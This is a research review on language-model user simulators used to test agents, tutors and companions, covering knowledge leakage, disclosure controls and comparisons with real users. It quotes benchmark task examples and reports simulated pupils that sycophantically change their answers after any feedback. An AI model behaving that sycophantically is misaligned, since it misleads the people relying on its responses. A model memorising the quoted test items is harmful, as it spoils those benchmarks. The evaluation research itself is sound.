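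The negative *F* is harder to interpret. It could mean that a familiar-sounding chemical seems less safe, whatever its record, or that bad records have a stronger effect than good ones. If familiarity had no effect, but a good record added 0.285 and a bad record subtracted 0.565, the formula would still give −0.140. The two components correspond to familiarity and content only if the assumptions behind the equations hold.

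The results varied widely by type of item:

| Type of item | *d*_pos | *d*_neg | *F* | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household chemicals | +0.285 | −0.565 | −0.140 | +0.425 |
| Food additives | +0.505 | −0.153 | +0.176 | +0.329 |
| Skincare | +0.315 | +0.162 | +0.238 | +0.077 |
| Supplements | +0.328 | +0.184 | +0.256 | +0.072 |
| Brands | +0.505 | +0.631 | +0.568 | −0.063 |
| Civic organisations | +0.052 | +0.244 | +0.148 | −0.096 |

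### How an average near zero hid two effects

Negative and positive gaps largely cancelled out across the 90 unfavourable items, leaving an average gap of only +0.077, with a 95% interval that included zero. The 32 household chemicals and food additives scored 0.359 below their twins, while the 32 brands and civic organisations scored 0.438 above theirs. The remaining 26 items averaged about +0.17. The small overall average therefore does not show that the models ignored what they knew about items with bad records.

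Lee and colleagues think the difference may come from the questions they asked. For household chemicals, they asked how safe the item was to use around the home, so knowledge of a hazard should lower the rating. For brands, they asked how likely the person was to buy from the company, and a company with a bad record may still seem a better choice than one nobody has heard of.

This explanation is tentative because the researchers grouped the items this way only after seeing the overall average, and each type of item had its own question. The reversal might therefore come from the items themselves. Asking about both the conduct of a company and buying from it, for the same set of companies, would help tell these explanations apart.

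In either case, a simulator's average could match the human average in real survey data even if the simulator's answers were too high on some questions and too low on others.

### What else could explain the gap

The names themselves may carry information. "Husk" is an English word and "humb" isn't, so a person who had never heard of psyllium husk might still guess that it comes from a plant. The twins' names also seem to contain clues. When the models rated items without playing anyone, they rated the twins of favourable items 0.791 points higher than the twins of unfavourable ones, although all the twins were invented. It is unclear whether such clues widened or narrowed the gap between real items and twins.

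Another weakness is that the researchers screened the invented names with the same models they later tested. Discarding every name that a model claimed to recognise may have removed the most convincing inventions, leaving twins that sounded less real than the items they were paired with. To check for this, the researchers sorted the twins into four groups by plausibility. The gap for favourable items was between 0.290 and 0.699 across the groups, so unconvincing names can't account for all of it. Screening with models not otherwise used in the study would have been a stronger safeguard.

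The study also didn't compare the simulated ratings with those of real people. People who know nothing about psyllium husk might also rate it slightly above Psyllyer humb, so a gap of zero may be the wrong standard. The study provides good evidence that simulated people treated real and invented items differently when told that they knew neither, but it can't show how far their ratings differ from those of real people, or in which direction.

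Lee and colleagues measured single ratings, not conversations. They suggest, but did not test, that the problem could extend to interactive tests such as τ-bench, where a simulated customer with knowledge of the database or the correct solution might be unnaturally cooperative. The customers and bookings in τ-bench are invented, so a model could have learned about them in training only from the published benchmark. The risk is greater when the hidden facts are common knowledge. For example, a model playing a pupil can almost certainly subtract, even if the pupil is not supposed to know how.

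### Simulated pupils who solve the problem

The most direct evidence from conversations comes from simulated pupils, which developers use to train teachers and test automated tutors. A simulated pupil has to make particular mistakes and keep making them until the teaching addresses their cause. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026), a theoretical paper, calls the difficulty of doing this a "competence paradox" and argues that developers should specify what the learner knows instead of relying on realistic language.

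In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) studied 130 conversations between teachers and simulated pupils. The pupils had profiles describing what they understood and which mistakes they should make. Two of the three lessons were on arithmetic, and the third was a science lesson about identifying a mystery substance.

The researchers classified the departures from simulated pupils' profiles that human reviewers had found. The pupil showed knowledge or used a method that its profile ruled out in 36.5% of departures in the addition lesson, 66.9% in subtraction and 55.4% in science. In a further 8% to 12%, it showed too much awareness of its own thinking, for example by recognising a misconception that it was supposed to hold. These figures don't measure how often simulated pupils know too much, because the researchers selected only conversations with at least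 one departure.

They then returned to subtraction and science cases in which the pupil had been too competent and tested whether the problem would recur. The table shows how often GPT-5.3-chat, which had played the original pupils, departed from the profile again.

| What the model received | Subtraction | Science |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's last question alone | 61.7% | 21.6% |
| The earlier conversation, included in its instructions | 90.0% | 47.1% |
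| The earlier conversation, replayed turn by turn | 88.3% | 37.3% |
| A new version of the earlier conversation, with its own replies | 70.0% | 33.3% |

Testing the simulated pupil with isolated questions would therefore have underestimated the problem in these cases. However, the selection of cases probably exaggerates the difference, because the researchers chose moments where this model had already failed mid-conversation, and replaying the same conversation was likely to make it fail again. Most of the other models showed a similar pattern, which suggests that selection isn't the whole explanation.

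More capable models generally departed from the profile less often. Setting GPT-5.5 to reason more gave slightly better results on isolated questions but worse results in conversation. The judgements are approximate. Four language models made most of them, and human reviewers agreed with the models' majority judgement in 81% of the roughly 200 cases they checked.

*Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (Do, Sonkar and Sachan, 2026) tested how simulated pupils respond to different kinds of correction. Suppose a pupil calculates 182 − 125 by subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in each column, and gets 63 instead of 57. Targeted feedback explains the mistake in borrowing, misaligned feedback addresses a mistake the pupil didn't make, and generic feedback states only that the answer is wrong. A believable simulated pupil should correct the answer much more often after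 targeted feedback than after the other two.

To measure this, the researchers defined a *Selective Flip Score*:

score = *F*_T − (*F*_M + *F*_G) ÷ 2

Here, *F*_T, *F*_M and *F*_G are the shares of pupils who change to the correct answer after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback. The score would be 1 for pupils who always correct themselves after targeted feedback and never otherwise. On arithmetic problems, Llama 3.3 70B gave the correct answer after 91% of targeted, 89% of misaligned and 73% of generic feedback, for a score of 0.10. Qwen3-4B did so after 94%, 93% and 92%, for a score of about 0.01. Prompts encouraging the models to consider whether the feedback was relevant made little difference.

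The low scores may partly reflect the test's design. The simulator received the wrong answer but no description of the misconception behind it, so it had to work out which feedback was relevant. A fuller profile might have raised the scores.

The results for generic feedback are more telling because "That's wrong" contains nothing that would lead a pupil from 63 to 57. The correct answer must have come from the model's own ability to subtract. Real pupils sometimes correct themselves after such a comment too, but a class in which 92% did so would have little need for a tutor. With simulated pupils like these, a tutor that gave irrelevant explanations would appear almost as effective as a good one.

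Training helped more than prompting did. Do and colleagues trained models on examples of pupils who changed their answers only after relevant feedback, which raised the score by up to 0.56. *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a different approach, in which developers try to remove the knowledge from the model. In that paper, human learners study by teaching a simulated pupil. If the pupil is too competent, the learners may stop explaining and accept its answers.

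### Simulated patients and their diagnoses

A simulated patient raises a similar problem, because the language model playing the patient may recognise the disease from the symptoms. In *STAGE-Med*, Li, Pu and colleagues (2026) used a single model to play both the patient and the hospital department that reports test results. They instructed it never to state or imply a diagnosis, then checked its replies to 500 questions and test requests. It named the patient's main diagnosis in 14 replies (2.8%). After a second prompt removed disease names from the replies, 8 cases remained. All were findings that are also diagnoses, such as a broken rib, which have no neutral description.

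The rate is low, but the check counted only diagnoses mentioned by name. A patient who listed the classic signs of a disease in textbook order would have passed. The result also doesn't show whether the named diagnoses came from world knowledge or from the hospital record.

Evidence suggests that removing disease names from a case description isn't enough to hide the diagnosis. Many medical benchmarks begin with a case summary written after doctors had reached a diagnosis. In *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, Zhu, Li and Mao (2026) gave four language models different descriptions of the same emergency patients. The models identified the diagnosis in 25.4% of cases when the description was based on arrival records and earlier medical history, 39.7% when it was a benchmark-style summary, and 45.3% when it was a history taken from discharge notes. Deleting disease names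 lowered all the scores but left the differences between them almost unchanged. Other words still indicated the diagnosis, such as "melena", a medical term for black stools caused by bleeding in the gut.

Some of this advantage is legitimate, because the arrival records lacked the fuller history a doctor would normally take. The researchers therefore treat the differences as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. They also found that giving the diagnosis to models that simulated laboratory results made those results at most 1.4 percentage points more revealing, so a simulator that knows the diagnosis doesn't always leak it. But neither study measured how often simulated patients hint at a diagnosis while talking.

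Simulated psychotherapy clients may also reveal too much because their prompts often contain a clinician's account of the case, which links the client's experiences, beliefs and habits. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Words Caught in the Heart* that this can lead the simulator to explain the client's difficulties more clearly than the client could. A person who habitually dismisses their own achievements might at first say only that praise makes them uncomfortable. If the simulated client describes the whole pattern, the therapist has less to discover. Xiao and colleagues designed their simulator to avoid this. They measured how natural its language sounded and how closely its disclosures followed real dialogues, but not how often other simulators showed too much insight.

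### Characters who know how the story ends

Researchers had already found similar failures in language models that played fictional characters. *TimeChara* (Ahn, Lee and colleagues, 2024) contains 10,895 questions for 14 characters from four series of novels, with each character placed at a particular point in the story. In one example, the model plays Harry Potter in his fifth year at school. When asked about his wife, it names Ginny Weasley, whom he marries years later.

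The prompt included an instruction not to mention anything from the character's future. On a sample of 200 questions about future events, GPT-4o followed this instruction 46% of the time. None of the standard methods tested, including worked examples and asking the model to correct itself, achieved more than 51%.

A more successful method had two steps. The model first identified where in the books the event took place and whether the character had reached that point. If the event was still in the character's future, the prompt for the character's reply then included a warning about it. GPT-4o's score on these questions rose to 94.5%, which suggests that the model could usually tell which events the character shouldn't know about but often failed to apply this while playing the role. However, the model sometimes misjudged the timing or whether the character was present, so accuracy on questions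 about past events that the character had witnessed fell from 90% to 83%.

These models are now old, and the questions were designed to provoke mistakes, so the percentages aren't reliable estimates for current simulators. Many of the questions mentioned the future event, for example by asking how the character felt when it happened. An ordinary conversation about customer service or films would rarely prompt the simulator so directly to use knowledge the user shouldn't have.

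### When one model writes both sides

If a single model writes the whole conversation, nothing separates what one speaker knows from what the other knows. In *Is this the real life?*, Xuhui Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024) compared this method with one in which two models took turns, each given only its own character's private information. They tested GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, both now old models, on 90 social situations.

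In one situation, two strangers at a party, each with a private list of friends, try to find out whether they have a friend in common. On a scale from 0 at the start of the conversation to 1 at the end, the shared friend's name first appeared at 0.13 on average when a single writer produced both sides, and at 0.39 with separate speakers. The single writer had both lists in its prompt, so one character could "guess" the right name almost at once.

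The researchers also tried separate speakers who could each read the other's private information. On tasks that required cooperation, such as finding the friend, these speakers did about as well as the single writer, so its advantage there came mainly from the shared information. But in bargaining over second-hand goods, they still did worse than the single writer. It completed the sale in 94% of the conversations, compared with 30% for separate speakers who could not read each other's information. The single writer had access to both sides' limits, but it also seems to have steered the characters towards agreement.

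Other models trained on conversations written this way can also pick up their faults. Xuhui Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on them and tested it with separate speakers. It completed 93% of sales, apparently because it had learned to agree readily. It barely improved at finding shared friends, and in one example it immediately asked about particular names, though it no longer had the other person's list.

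## Controlling what the simulated user discloses

A simulator can't answer questions about facts it doesn't have, so most tests give it some facts and try to control when it reveals them. The simplest control is a one-sentence instruction in the prompt. Under stricter controls, whether the simulator reveals a fact depends on the question asked, the stage of the task or how well the evaluated system has behaved.

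### Telling the simulator to wait

Plain instructions, such as the τ-bench rule against giving away everything at once, leave the choice of what to reveal entirely to the model playing the user. UserProxyBench found that simulators given such instructions often disclose too much.

*ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang et al., 2026) tested the same kind of prompt on the retail tasks of τ³-bench, a corrected version of τ²-bench. A language model judged that the simulator violated a constraint in 44.8% of the conversations. Violations include revealing something too early, mentioning the instructions and accepting an option that the instructions rule out, so the figure is an upper limit on early disclosure.

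In one of their examples, the simulated user wants two train tickets from Cambridge to Bishops Stortford, and the agent lists ten trains. Under its instructions, the user should next ask for departures after 05:28, and only then choose the earliest arrival. Instead, the simulator compares the trains itself and tells the agent to book TR4404, which "arrives earliest". This is the right train, so the agent passes, although the user skipped a request that the agent should have had to handle.

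More elaborate prompting hardly helped. The violation rate was 46.4% when the simulator reasoned privately before replying, and 42.8% when the same model checked each reply and could retry up to three times. A model that overlooks a violation while writing may well overlook it again while checking. Zheng and colleagues also added detailed rules of behaviour to the ordinary prompt for two models on retail and airline tasks, and the overall score for the simulator's behaviour changed by −0.5 to +5.1 points out of 100.

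### Releasing only what a question matches

A more precise control replaces the general instruction with a list of facts and the questions that should prompt the simulated user to disclose them. In *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) use such a list for VagueBench, which tests whether a chat assistant asks for missing information. They took complete requests that real people had sent to a commercial assistant, labelled each piece of information and removed some of it.

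One of the resulting requests is simply "Palo Alto Japanese food". The simulator's prompt lists five hidden units. The user wants restaurant recommendations, near University Avenue, for a business meal, at about $120 per person, with a private room. Each unit has its own trigger words and a prepared reply. Five rules govern the simulator:

- A question releases a unit only if its meaning matches that unit. "Roughly how much do you want to spend?" matches the budget.
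- If a question matches nothing, the simulator gives a vague answer such as "you decide for me".
- The simulator never volunteers a unit.
- Each unit counts only once. If the assistant asks again, the simulator repeats the answer or says it has already mentioned it.
- A question that matches several units releases all of them.

If the assistant asks which area the user would like to dine in, the simulator replies "near University Avenue in downtown Palo Alto" and leaves out the budget. The same language model that plays the user decides which units match the question, so this control still relies on a prompt, and all the hidden units are in the model's context. But the rules make mistakes easier to find, because a reviewer can compare each reply with the question and the list of units. In a sample of 50 turns, an automatic reader and two human annotators largely agreed on which units each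 reply had disclosed. This check did not cover whether the question had matched those units.

The simulator in *MultiVerse* follows a similar rule. It answers only direct questions about its short list of facts and otherwise gives a reply such as "I don't know". In one task, the user asks an agent to add bread rolls and croissants to a customer's bakery order. The agent can find the delivery time in the customer's earlier order, but only the user knows the quantities. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro asks for the quantities and learns that the customer wants six rolls and 24 croissants. In another, it records one of each without asking and fails the task.

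*MultiVerse* makes one exception to this rule: the simulator may correct a wrong value the agent states, provided the agent can still change what it has done. An agent that announces it will order a dozen croissants could therefore learn the right number without asking. Allowing such corrections is more realistic and gives some credit to an agent that makes a sensible guess and mentions it.

In the tasks designed to require a question, agents succeeded in 4.7% of attempts when the user never replied and 50.5% when the user replied at least once. The missing facts may not explain the whole difference, because better agents may also be more likely to ask. Still, the 4.7% success rate suggests that agents could rarely guess the facts on the list.

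Matching rules work badly when a question is reasonable but broad. Under VagueBench's rules, a simulated user asked "any requirements for your meal?" reveals only that the meal is for business. A real diner would probably also mention the budget and the private room.

### Keeping the user's goals on a stack

VagueBench treats each fact separately, but customer-service tasks often require the user to disclose facts in a certain order. For example, a customer asks for one thing and mentions a second choice only if the first is unavailable. Zheng and colleagues built their ARGUS simulator to control this order with an agenda, the stack of pending actions that older rule-based simulators used.

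Before the conversation, a language model turns the user's written instructions into a profile and a list of tasks, keeping any fallbacks separate from the main requirements. At each turn, the simulator first updates a stack of tasks. It can add a task to the top (PUSH), remove a finished one (POP), change a task (MODIFY) or leave the stack alone (WAIT). It then writes the user's reply, which normally concerns the task on top.

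In one task, a customer called Yusuf Rossi wants to exchange his keyboard for a full-size one with clicky keys and a backlight. If the agent asks what he is looking for, the simulator should name these three features. The fallback becomes active only when the agent reports that no keyboard has all three, and Yusuf then says he would accept one without a backlight.

ARGUS reduced constraint violations on the retail tasks to 21.7%, about half the rate for the plain prompt. It helped much less with fallbacks, making errors in following conditional instructions in 11.7% of its conversations, compared with 12.6% to 14.7% for the other simulators. Human annotators agreed less often on this criterion than on any other, so this small improvement is uncertain.

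Violations may remain partly because the step that writes the reply still receives the whole agenda. Zheng and colleagues designed it this way so that the simulator wouldn't lose track of later goals, but it also leaves facts in the model's context before the user should disclose them. In addition, no later step checks the stack, so if the first step removes a task too early, the user may never make the request.

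With the largest model as the simulator, the agent's success rate rose from 50.4% to 64.4% on retail tasks when the simulator became stricter, but fell from 47.2% to 42.4% on airline tasks. Zheng and colleagues attribute such gains to the simulator making fewer mistakes about the user's goals, since an agent can't complete a request that the simulated user fails to make.

With the two steps, a conversation with the largest model cost about 1.2 cents, compared with 0.24 cents with the plain prompt. The researchers then trained a much smaller model to work the same way, which cost about 0.1 cents per conversation. It scored 85.8 for behaviour on the retail tasks, compared with the large model's 73.1 with a plain prompt and 91.3 with ARGUS.

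### Gates that depend on the system's behaviour

In all these designs, the simulated user will answer any suitable question. This is a poor model of someone talking about a painful subject, who may not confide in a listener they don't trust. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator for testing AI companions, which are chatbots that offer emotional support. What the simulated user may reveal depends on how the companion has treated them.

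Five successive gates control what the simulated user discloses. The last column of the table comes from one invented user, a woman whose parents keep pressing her to meet potential husbands.

| Level | Gate | What opens it | What she may now reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Opening | Nothing | Her parents' pressure annoys her |
| 1 | Asked | A relevant open question, or the topic comes up naturally | Nothing new |
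| 2 | Felt heard | The companion accurately reflects what she said, without judging or advising | She does want someone with her |
| 3 | Felt safe | The companion keeps this up for at least two exchanges in a row | Her last partner left her and she isn't over it |
| 4 | Deep trust | The companion also responds well to a disclosure of feelings | She fears that nobody will ever truly want her |

If the companion argues that her parents mean well, she discloses nothing deeper and laughs off the idea of wanting company. If it says that constant pressure must be wearing, she may admit that she wants a partner. An open gate permits a disclosure but doesn't require it, so the simulator may never reveal the last item.

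The rules also specify how the user loses trust. A lecture lowers the level by one. A bland reply lowers any level above 1 to level 1, so that a companion can't keep the user's trust with empty phrases. At level 4, a bland reply therefore lowers trust by three levels, compared with one for a lecture. Other designers may disagree with this choice, but explicit rules let them see it, whereas a prompt that just asked for a guarded user would not.

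A program applied these rules while Liu and colleagues generated training conversations, in which the same invented person met companions that behaved well, badly or inconsistently. During a test, no program controls the level, so the trained model has to judge the companion's behaviour for itself. The researchers can replay the rules afterwards to check the model's judgement.

To test whether the model had learned to do this, they gave each of 100 invented people two conversations, one with a good companion and one with a companion that touched on sore points. A person scored +1 for revealing feelings only to the good companion, −1 for revealing them only to the bad one and 0 otherwise. In English, the average was 0.14 for an untrained model and 0.68 after training.

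The invented conversations were essential. In Chinese, a smaller model scored 0.61 when trained only on invented conversations, 0.52 when real ones were added, and 0.08 when trained only on real ones. The real companions behaved well in only 2.28% of the rated conversations, so the model had little chance to learn from those conversations how people respond to a good listener.

The gates also affected comparisons among 12 companions. When Liu and colleagues left each fact's gate out of the training data, companions moved by up to three places in the ranking, compared with up to one place when the original simulator was rerun with a new random seed. One rerun gives only a rough estimate of chance variation, so the gates' effect may be smaller than it looks. Using a prompted GPT-5.1 as the simulated user moved companions by at most two places but raised every companion's score by 0.521 points.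 Scores from two simulators may therefore not be comparable even when their rankings are similar.

The ladder rests on a theory of how trust develops that real conversations only partly support. In 999 real conversations, people revealed deeper material more often after a gate had opened. But the companion's progress through the gates did not clearly predict how much a person eventually revealed. An apparent link between the two shrank from 0.49 to 0.15, with a margin of error that included zero, when the judge rated the companion and the user separately. Some people also confide in a chatbot more readily than the ladder allows. A companion can therefore do well with simulated users by following the theory without being good at getting real people to open up.

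### Profiles and models based on real users

Another approach is to copy how real people write and share information. *RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan et al., 2026) does this using WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. GPT-4o analysed each person's messages and wrote a profile of up to 15 instructions, most with quoted examples. One profile includes an instruction to leave out final punctuation in one-line replies, as in "please check it". The analysis also covers how many requests a person makes per message, which distinguishes people who state everything at once from those who add details gradually.

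The researchers gave simulators the goals from 600 real conversations, and GPT-4o judged whether each simulated user matched the real one in five respects. Adding user profiles raised the average match rate from 24.2% to 45.3%. Technical knowledge matched in about 93% of cases with or without a profile, while the average for the other four respects rose from 7% to 33%. The match rate for how people share information, one of those four, rose from 8% to 36%, so even with a profile the simulators usually failed to share information the way the real person did.

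These gains may not fully carry over to new conversations. The researchers removed quotations that came from the conversation under test. But in 150 of the 600 cases, that conversation was the only one they had for the person, and the instructions drawn from it stayed in the profile, so the simulator had a description of the behaviour it was supposed to reproduce.

Zhu and colleagues next gave such profiles to six simulators on τ-bench, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. The agent's average success rate fell by 3.2 percentage points on airline tasks and 3.5 on retail tasks. Individual results ranged from a 7.3-point rise to a 15.5-point fall.

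In one airline task, a simulator without a profile asks the agent to cancel two reservations, gives their codes and says not to change the other passengers' bookings. A simulator with a terse profile tells the agent to "proceed with cancelling the reservations as listed", and the agent cancels four. This failure is informative because real customers write terse messages too, and a careful agent would have checked which reservations the customer meant.

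In another failed task, the simulated customer is supposed to insist on a refund five times and then give up without cancelling. With a hesitant profile, the simulator instead agrees to cancel at the first attempt. The profile has overridden the task, and the agent fails for doing what the customer asked. The drop of about 3 points therefore reflects both more realistic customers and broken tasks.

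Developers can also train a model to play users. The best-known example is UserLM, which learns to write the user's side of a conversation instead of the assistant's. Liu and colleagues cite the UserLM developers' finding that changing the simulator moved the same assistant's score by 17.2 percentage points.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained a small model by comparing its replies with those of real people. A judge reads a person's earlier messages and two possible replies, one real and one from the model. It gives a score *s* from 1, if the real reply seems much more likely to be the person's, to 7, if the model's does. The reward is

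reward = (min(*s*, 5) − 1) ÷ 6

A score of 4, where the judge can't tell the model from the real person, earns 0.5. Scores of 5, 6 and 7, where the model seems more human than the real person, all earn 0.67, so the model gains nothing by scoring above 5. Wang and colleagues chose this reward because a person could say many different things at the same point in a conversation, and a model rewarded only for matching the recorded reply would get no credit for the others.

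The method produced more human-like replies in chat, but its reward contains no list of facts to withhold. If real users tend to state their budget in the first message, the model should learn to do so too. That is realistic, but it discloses the budget too early for a test of whether the assistant asks about it. The model could also invent a budget that suits the person but contradicts the answer key. A purpose-trained user model therefore needs a separate control on facts. Liu and colleagues used mixed training data and found that adding real conversations did not detectably weaken the gates, which suggests that human-like replies and control over facts can be combined.

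### Instructions that affect more than intended

Designers often try to control a simulated user by describing a temperament, such as "angry" or "private". Zhu and colleagues found that models tend to exaggerate these descriptions in different ways. When the instruction said the customer was "extremely distraught", Llama 3 70B wrote stage directions for sobbing and choking back tears, while GPT-4o wrote only "I'm really upset right now." GPT-5-mini's messages averaged 1,218 characters with such instructions and 514 without them.

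Removing the instructions about behaviour from the retail tasks raised the agent's success rate with all six simulators, from an average of 61.4% to 68.4%. It made almost no difference on airline tasks. Exaggeration may not explain the whole retail effect, because real customers who are upset can also be harder to help. But the increase ranged from 1.8 to 16.7 points depending on the simulator, so the same instructions made the test much harder with some simulators than with others.

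An instruction to be guarded could cause the same problem, since one model might hesitate to share personal details while another might refuse to give an order number. Zhu and colleagues recommend pairing each instruction with real examples, which show how strong the trait is in that person. Even with examples, a profile for writing style can change what the simulator reveals. Claude 3 Sonnet tended to volunteer information it should have withheld, and a terse profile accidentally corrected this.

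Recommender tests have a similar problem. Some simulators give each simulated user an activity trait that should control only how long it browses pages of recommendations. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, found that the trait also changes what the simulated user likes. The table shows results for Agent4Rec, one of the two simulators they tested, with lists of 20 films. "Suitable" films are those the recommender ranked highest for that user, and the rest came from the bottom of its ranking.

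| Suitable films in the list | Activity setting | Average pages viewed | Satisfaction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | Low | 1.00 | 3.18 |
| 10 of 20 | High | 3.10 | 7.44 |
| 2 of 20 | Low | 1.00 | 3.06 |
| 2 of 20 | High | 3.89 | 6.51 |

Active users gave the poor list twice the score that inactive users gave the better one. Among users with the same activity level, the better list still scored higher. Comparing scores from groups with different mixes of active and inactive users can therefore mislead. In a separate analysis, the more active simulated users chose items that matched their stated tastes less closely.

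Ratings from real users don't show this generosity. In the MovieLens film data, more active users gave lower ratings on average, and a set of CD ratings showed the same pattern much more weakly. Kim and colleagues interpret this as a sign that active users are stricter, but these users may have already rated their favourites and moved on to films they like less.

Their remedy sets a standard based on how often the user's favourite categories appeared in past choices, then tells the simulator whether each page is above, near or below it. The simulator must stop after two poor pages in a row, however active the user is. Like ARGUS, this method takes one decision out of the general prompt and gives it an explicit rule.

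### Strict release or natural conversation

Strict release makes tests easier to compare, because the same question should produce the same fact whichever system asks it. It also makes leakage easier to check. An auditor of VagueBench only has to see whether the assistant asked for a detail, whereas auditing a natural simulator means judging whether a real person might have volunteered it.

However, strict release can favour an assistant that questions the user like a form. VagueBench measures efficiency as

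hidden units recovered ÷ turns spent asking

An assistant that asks the Palo Alto diner for the area, occasion, budget and seating in one message recovers four units in one turn and scores 4, while one that asks for them one at a time scores 1. The simulator answers every part of the four-part question, but a real person might answer only some of it or give up. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their results as an upper limit, since real users also change the subject and discover their preferences as they go.

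They do guard against needless questions by including complete requests, which an assistant should answer at once. When they prompted a model to ask for missing information, it also asked questions in response to 42.8% of the complete requests. A version trained with their method did so for only 5.2%.

Systems that infer well are harder to score fairly. One of VagueBench's measures counts any direct answer to a vague request as a mistake, even if the assistant guessed correctly. Two human annotators agreed that at least 96% of the vague requests called for a question, but they could see the complete request. Anyone who knows that the diner wants a private room is likely to think the assistant should have asked.

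A second measure compares the final answer with the complete request, and good guesses evidently raise the score. On the vaguest requests, which kept only about 19% of the original information, GPT-5.4 scored 0.53 out of 1 although it asked a question in just 10.8% of cases. If it had used only what the user stated, it would have scored at most about 0.4, even with a perfect result every time it asked. The model trained to ask scored 0.67, so asking still helped, but by less than it would appear to in a comparison with an assistant that guessed badly.

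Real people also volunteer information, and a simulator that never does so can't test whether an assistant uses volunteered details. The designer can control how much the user volunteers by changing the opening message. VagueBench has a second set of vague requests that keep about 77% of the original information and obscure only what the user wants done. Running both sets tests an assistant with forthcoming and reticent users, while every assistant still receives the same openings. A designer could also have the simulator volunteer a detail at a set turn.

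### Choosing a control

The choice depends on what the score is for.

| Purpose of the test | Suitable control | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Quick trials during development | Plain instructions | Read a sample of conversations for early disclosure |
| Comparing how well assistants ask for missing facts | Matching rules | Include complete requests and some broad questions |
| Testing agents on tasks with several requests or fallbacks | An agenda | Confirm that each fallback appears only after its trigger |
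| Testing systems that must earn a user's trust | Disclosure gates | Compare the ladder with real conversations in that setting |
| Finding weaknesses before launch | Profiles from real users, or a purpose-trained user model | Confirm that the simulator kept to the task's facts and goal |

A team choosing between two agents and preparing one of them for launch may need two simulators. It can rank the agents with strict release, then run the same tasks with realistic profiles to look for new failures. The team should read those failures before counting them against the agent. In the two airline cases, both agents scored zero, although one should have asked a question and the other did what the customer told it to do.

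## Comparing results from simulated users and real people

Even if a simulated user follows its instructions and reveals each fact at the right moment, the agent may succeed more or less often than it would with real customers. To measure the difference, researchers have to run the same test with people instead of the simulator.

### Running τ-bench with 451 people

Xuhui Zhou and colleagues recruited three groups of participants, who followed the instructions that the simulator normally receives. Across 165 tasks, the participants produced 495 conversations with an agent based on GPT-5.2. The researchers ran the same tasks and agent with 31 language models playing the customer, including four trained specially to imitate people.

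The researchers then compared four kinds of behaviour:

| Behaviour | Examples of what the researchers counted |
|---|---|
| Communication style | Length of messages, very short messages, polite words |
| Information pattern | Share of the user's words in the first two messages, identifiers such as order numbers per message |
| Clarification | Expressions of doubt or certainty, questions, pushback |
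| Reaction to errors | Emotional or accusatory words, switches to a different request |

For each measure, they calculated how similar the simulator was to people:

similarity = 100 × 2 × (the smaller of the two values) ÷ (the simulator's value + the human value)

For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages contained polite words, compared with 15.3% of people's, for a similarity of 48. Only 1.0% of its messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, for a similarity of 7.

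The formula ignores the direction of a difference. A simulator that gives twice as many identifiers as people scores 67, and so does one that gives half as many. A low score for information pattern therefore doesn't prove that a simulator discloses too much. The scores for reactions to errors are also approximate, because the researchers counted certain words anywhere in the conversation without checking whether the agent had just made an error.

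### Calibration error and the User-Sim Index

*Calibration error* measures how far the agent's success rate with simulated users differs from its success rate with people. The researchers sort the tasks into bins by difficulty, find the gap in each bin and take a weighted average:

calibration error = sum over bins of (share of tasks in the bin) × |success rate with simulator − success rate with people|

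Suppose a test has 60 easy tasks and 40 hard ones. On the easy tasks, the agent succeeds 90% of the time with the simulator and 80% with people. On the hard tasks, the rates are 30% and 50%. The calibration error is

0.6 × |0.90 − 0.80| + 0.4 × |0.30 − 0.50| = 0.06 + 0.08 = 0.14

The agent's overall success rates are 66% and 68%, so a comparison of averages would suggest that the simulator was almost perfect.

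Xuhui Zhou and colleagues combined their results into a *User-Sim Index*, the average of six scores out of 100: the four behaviour scores, a calibration score of 100 × (1 − calibration error), and a score for how closely a model's answers to a survey about the conversations matched people's answers. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, reached 76.0. Comparing the groups of people with one another gave an index of 92.7. These groups had a calibration error of 0.081, so we can't reasonably expect a simulator's error to reach zero.

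Style accounts for 42% of the gap between DeepSeek-V3.1 and people, while information pattern accounts for only 11%. A developer could therefore raise a simulator's index considerably without changing what information it discloses.

Small differences in the index are unreliable because the paper's two tables of calibration errors disagree for many models. GPT-4o-mini's error is 0.382 in one and 0.123 in the other, which changes its index from 67.8 to 72.1. DeepSeek-V3.1's index is 76.0 with either table.

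### Why simulated customers seem easier

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time. Xuhui Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" and attribute it to simulated customers who volunteer information, cooperate when the agent makes mistakes and rarely get annoyed.

The evidence that simulated users disclose information earlier than people is mixed. On a subset of 50 tasks, people wrote 32% of their words in their first two messages, while GPT-5-mini wrote 43%. But this share also depends on the length of the conversation, so a simulator can appear to disclose early just because it finishes in fewer messages. If all messages are equally long, the first two contain 25% of the words in an eight-message conversation and 40% in a five-message one.

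One of the paper's examples shows the difficulty. A person and a GPT-4o simulator both ask to return an air purifier that doesn't work well. When the agent asks for identification, the person types "Daiki Johnson 80273", and the simulator gives the same name and postcode in full sentences. The person needs eight turns and the simulator three, but this is partly because the agent at first fails to identify the person. The simulator is more polite and talkative, but it gives hardly any information early.

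Cooperation doesn't always help the agent, either. In one airline task, the agent finds the wrong reservation, and the real person replies "Wrong reservation" twice. When the simulator plays the customer, the agent says that a reservation is for a different trip, and the simulator tells it to add three bags to that reservation anyway. Being this agreeable could make the agent fail a task that it would have completed if the customer had objected.

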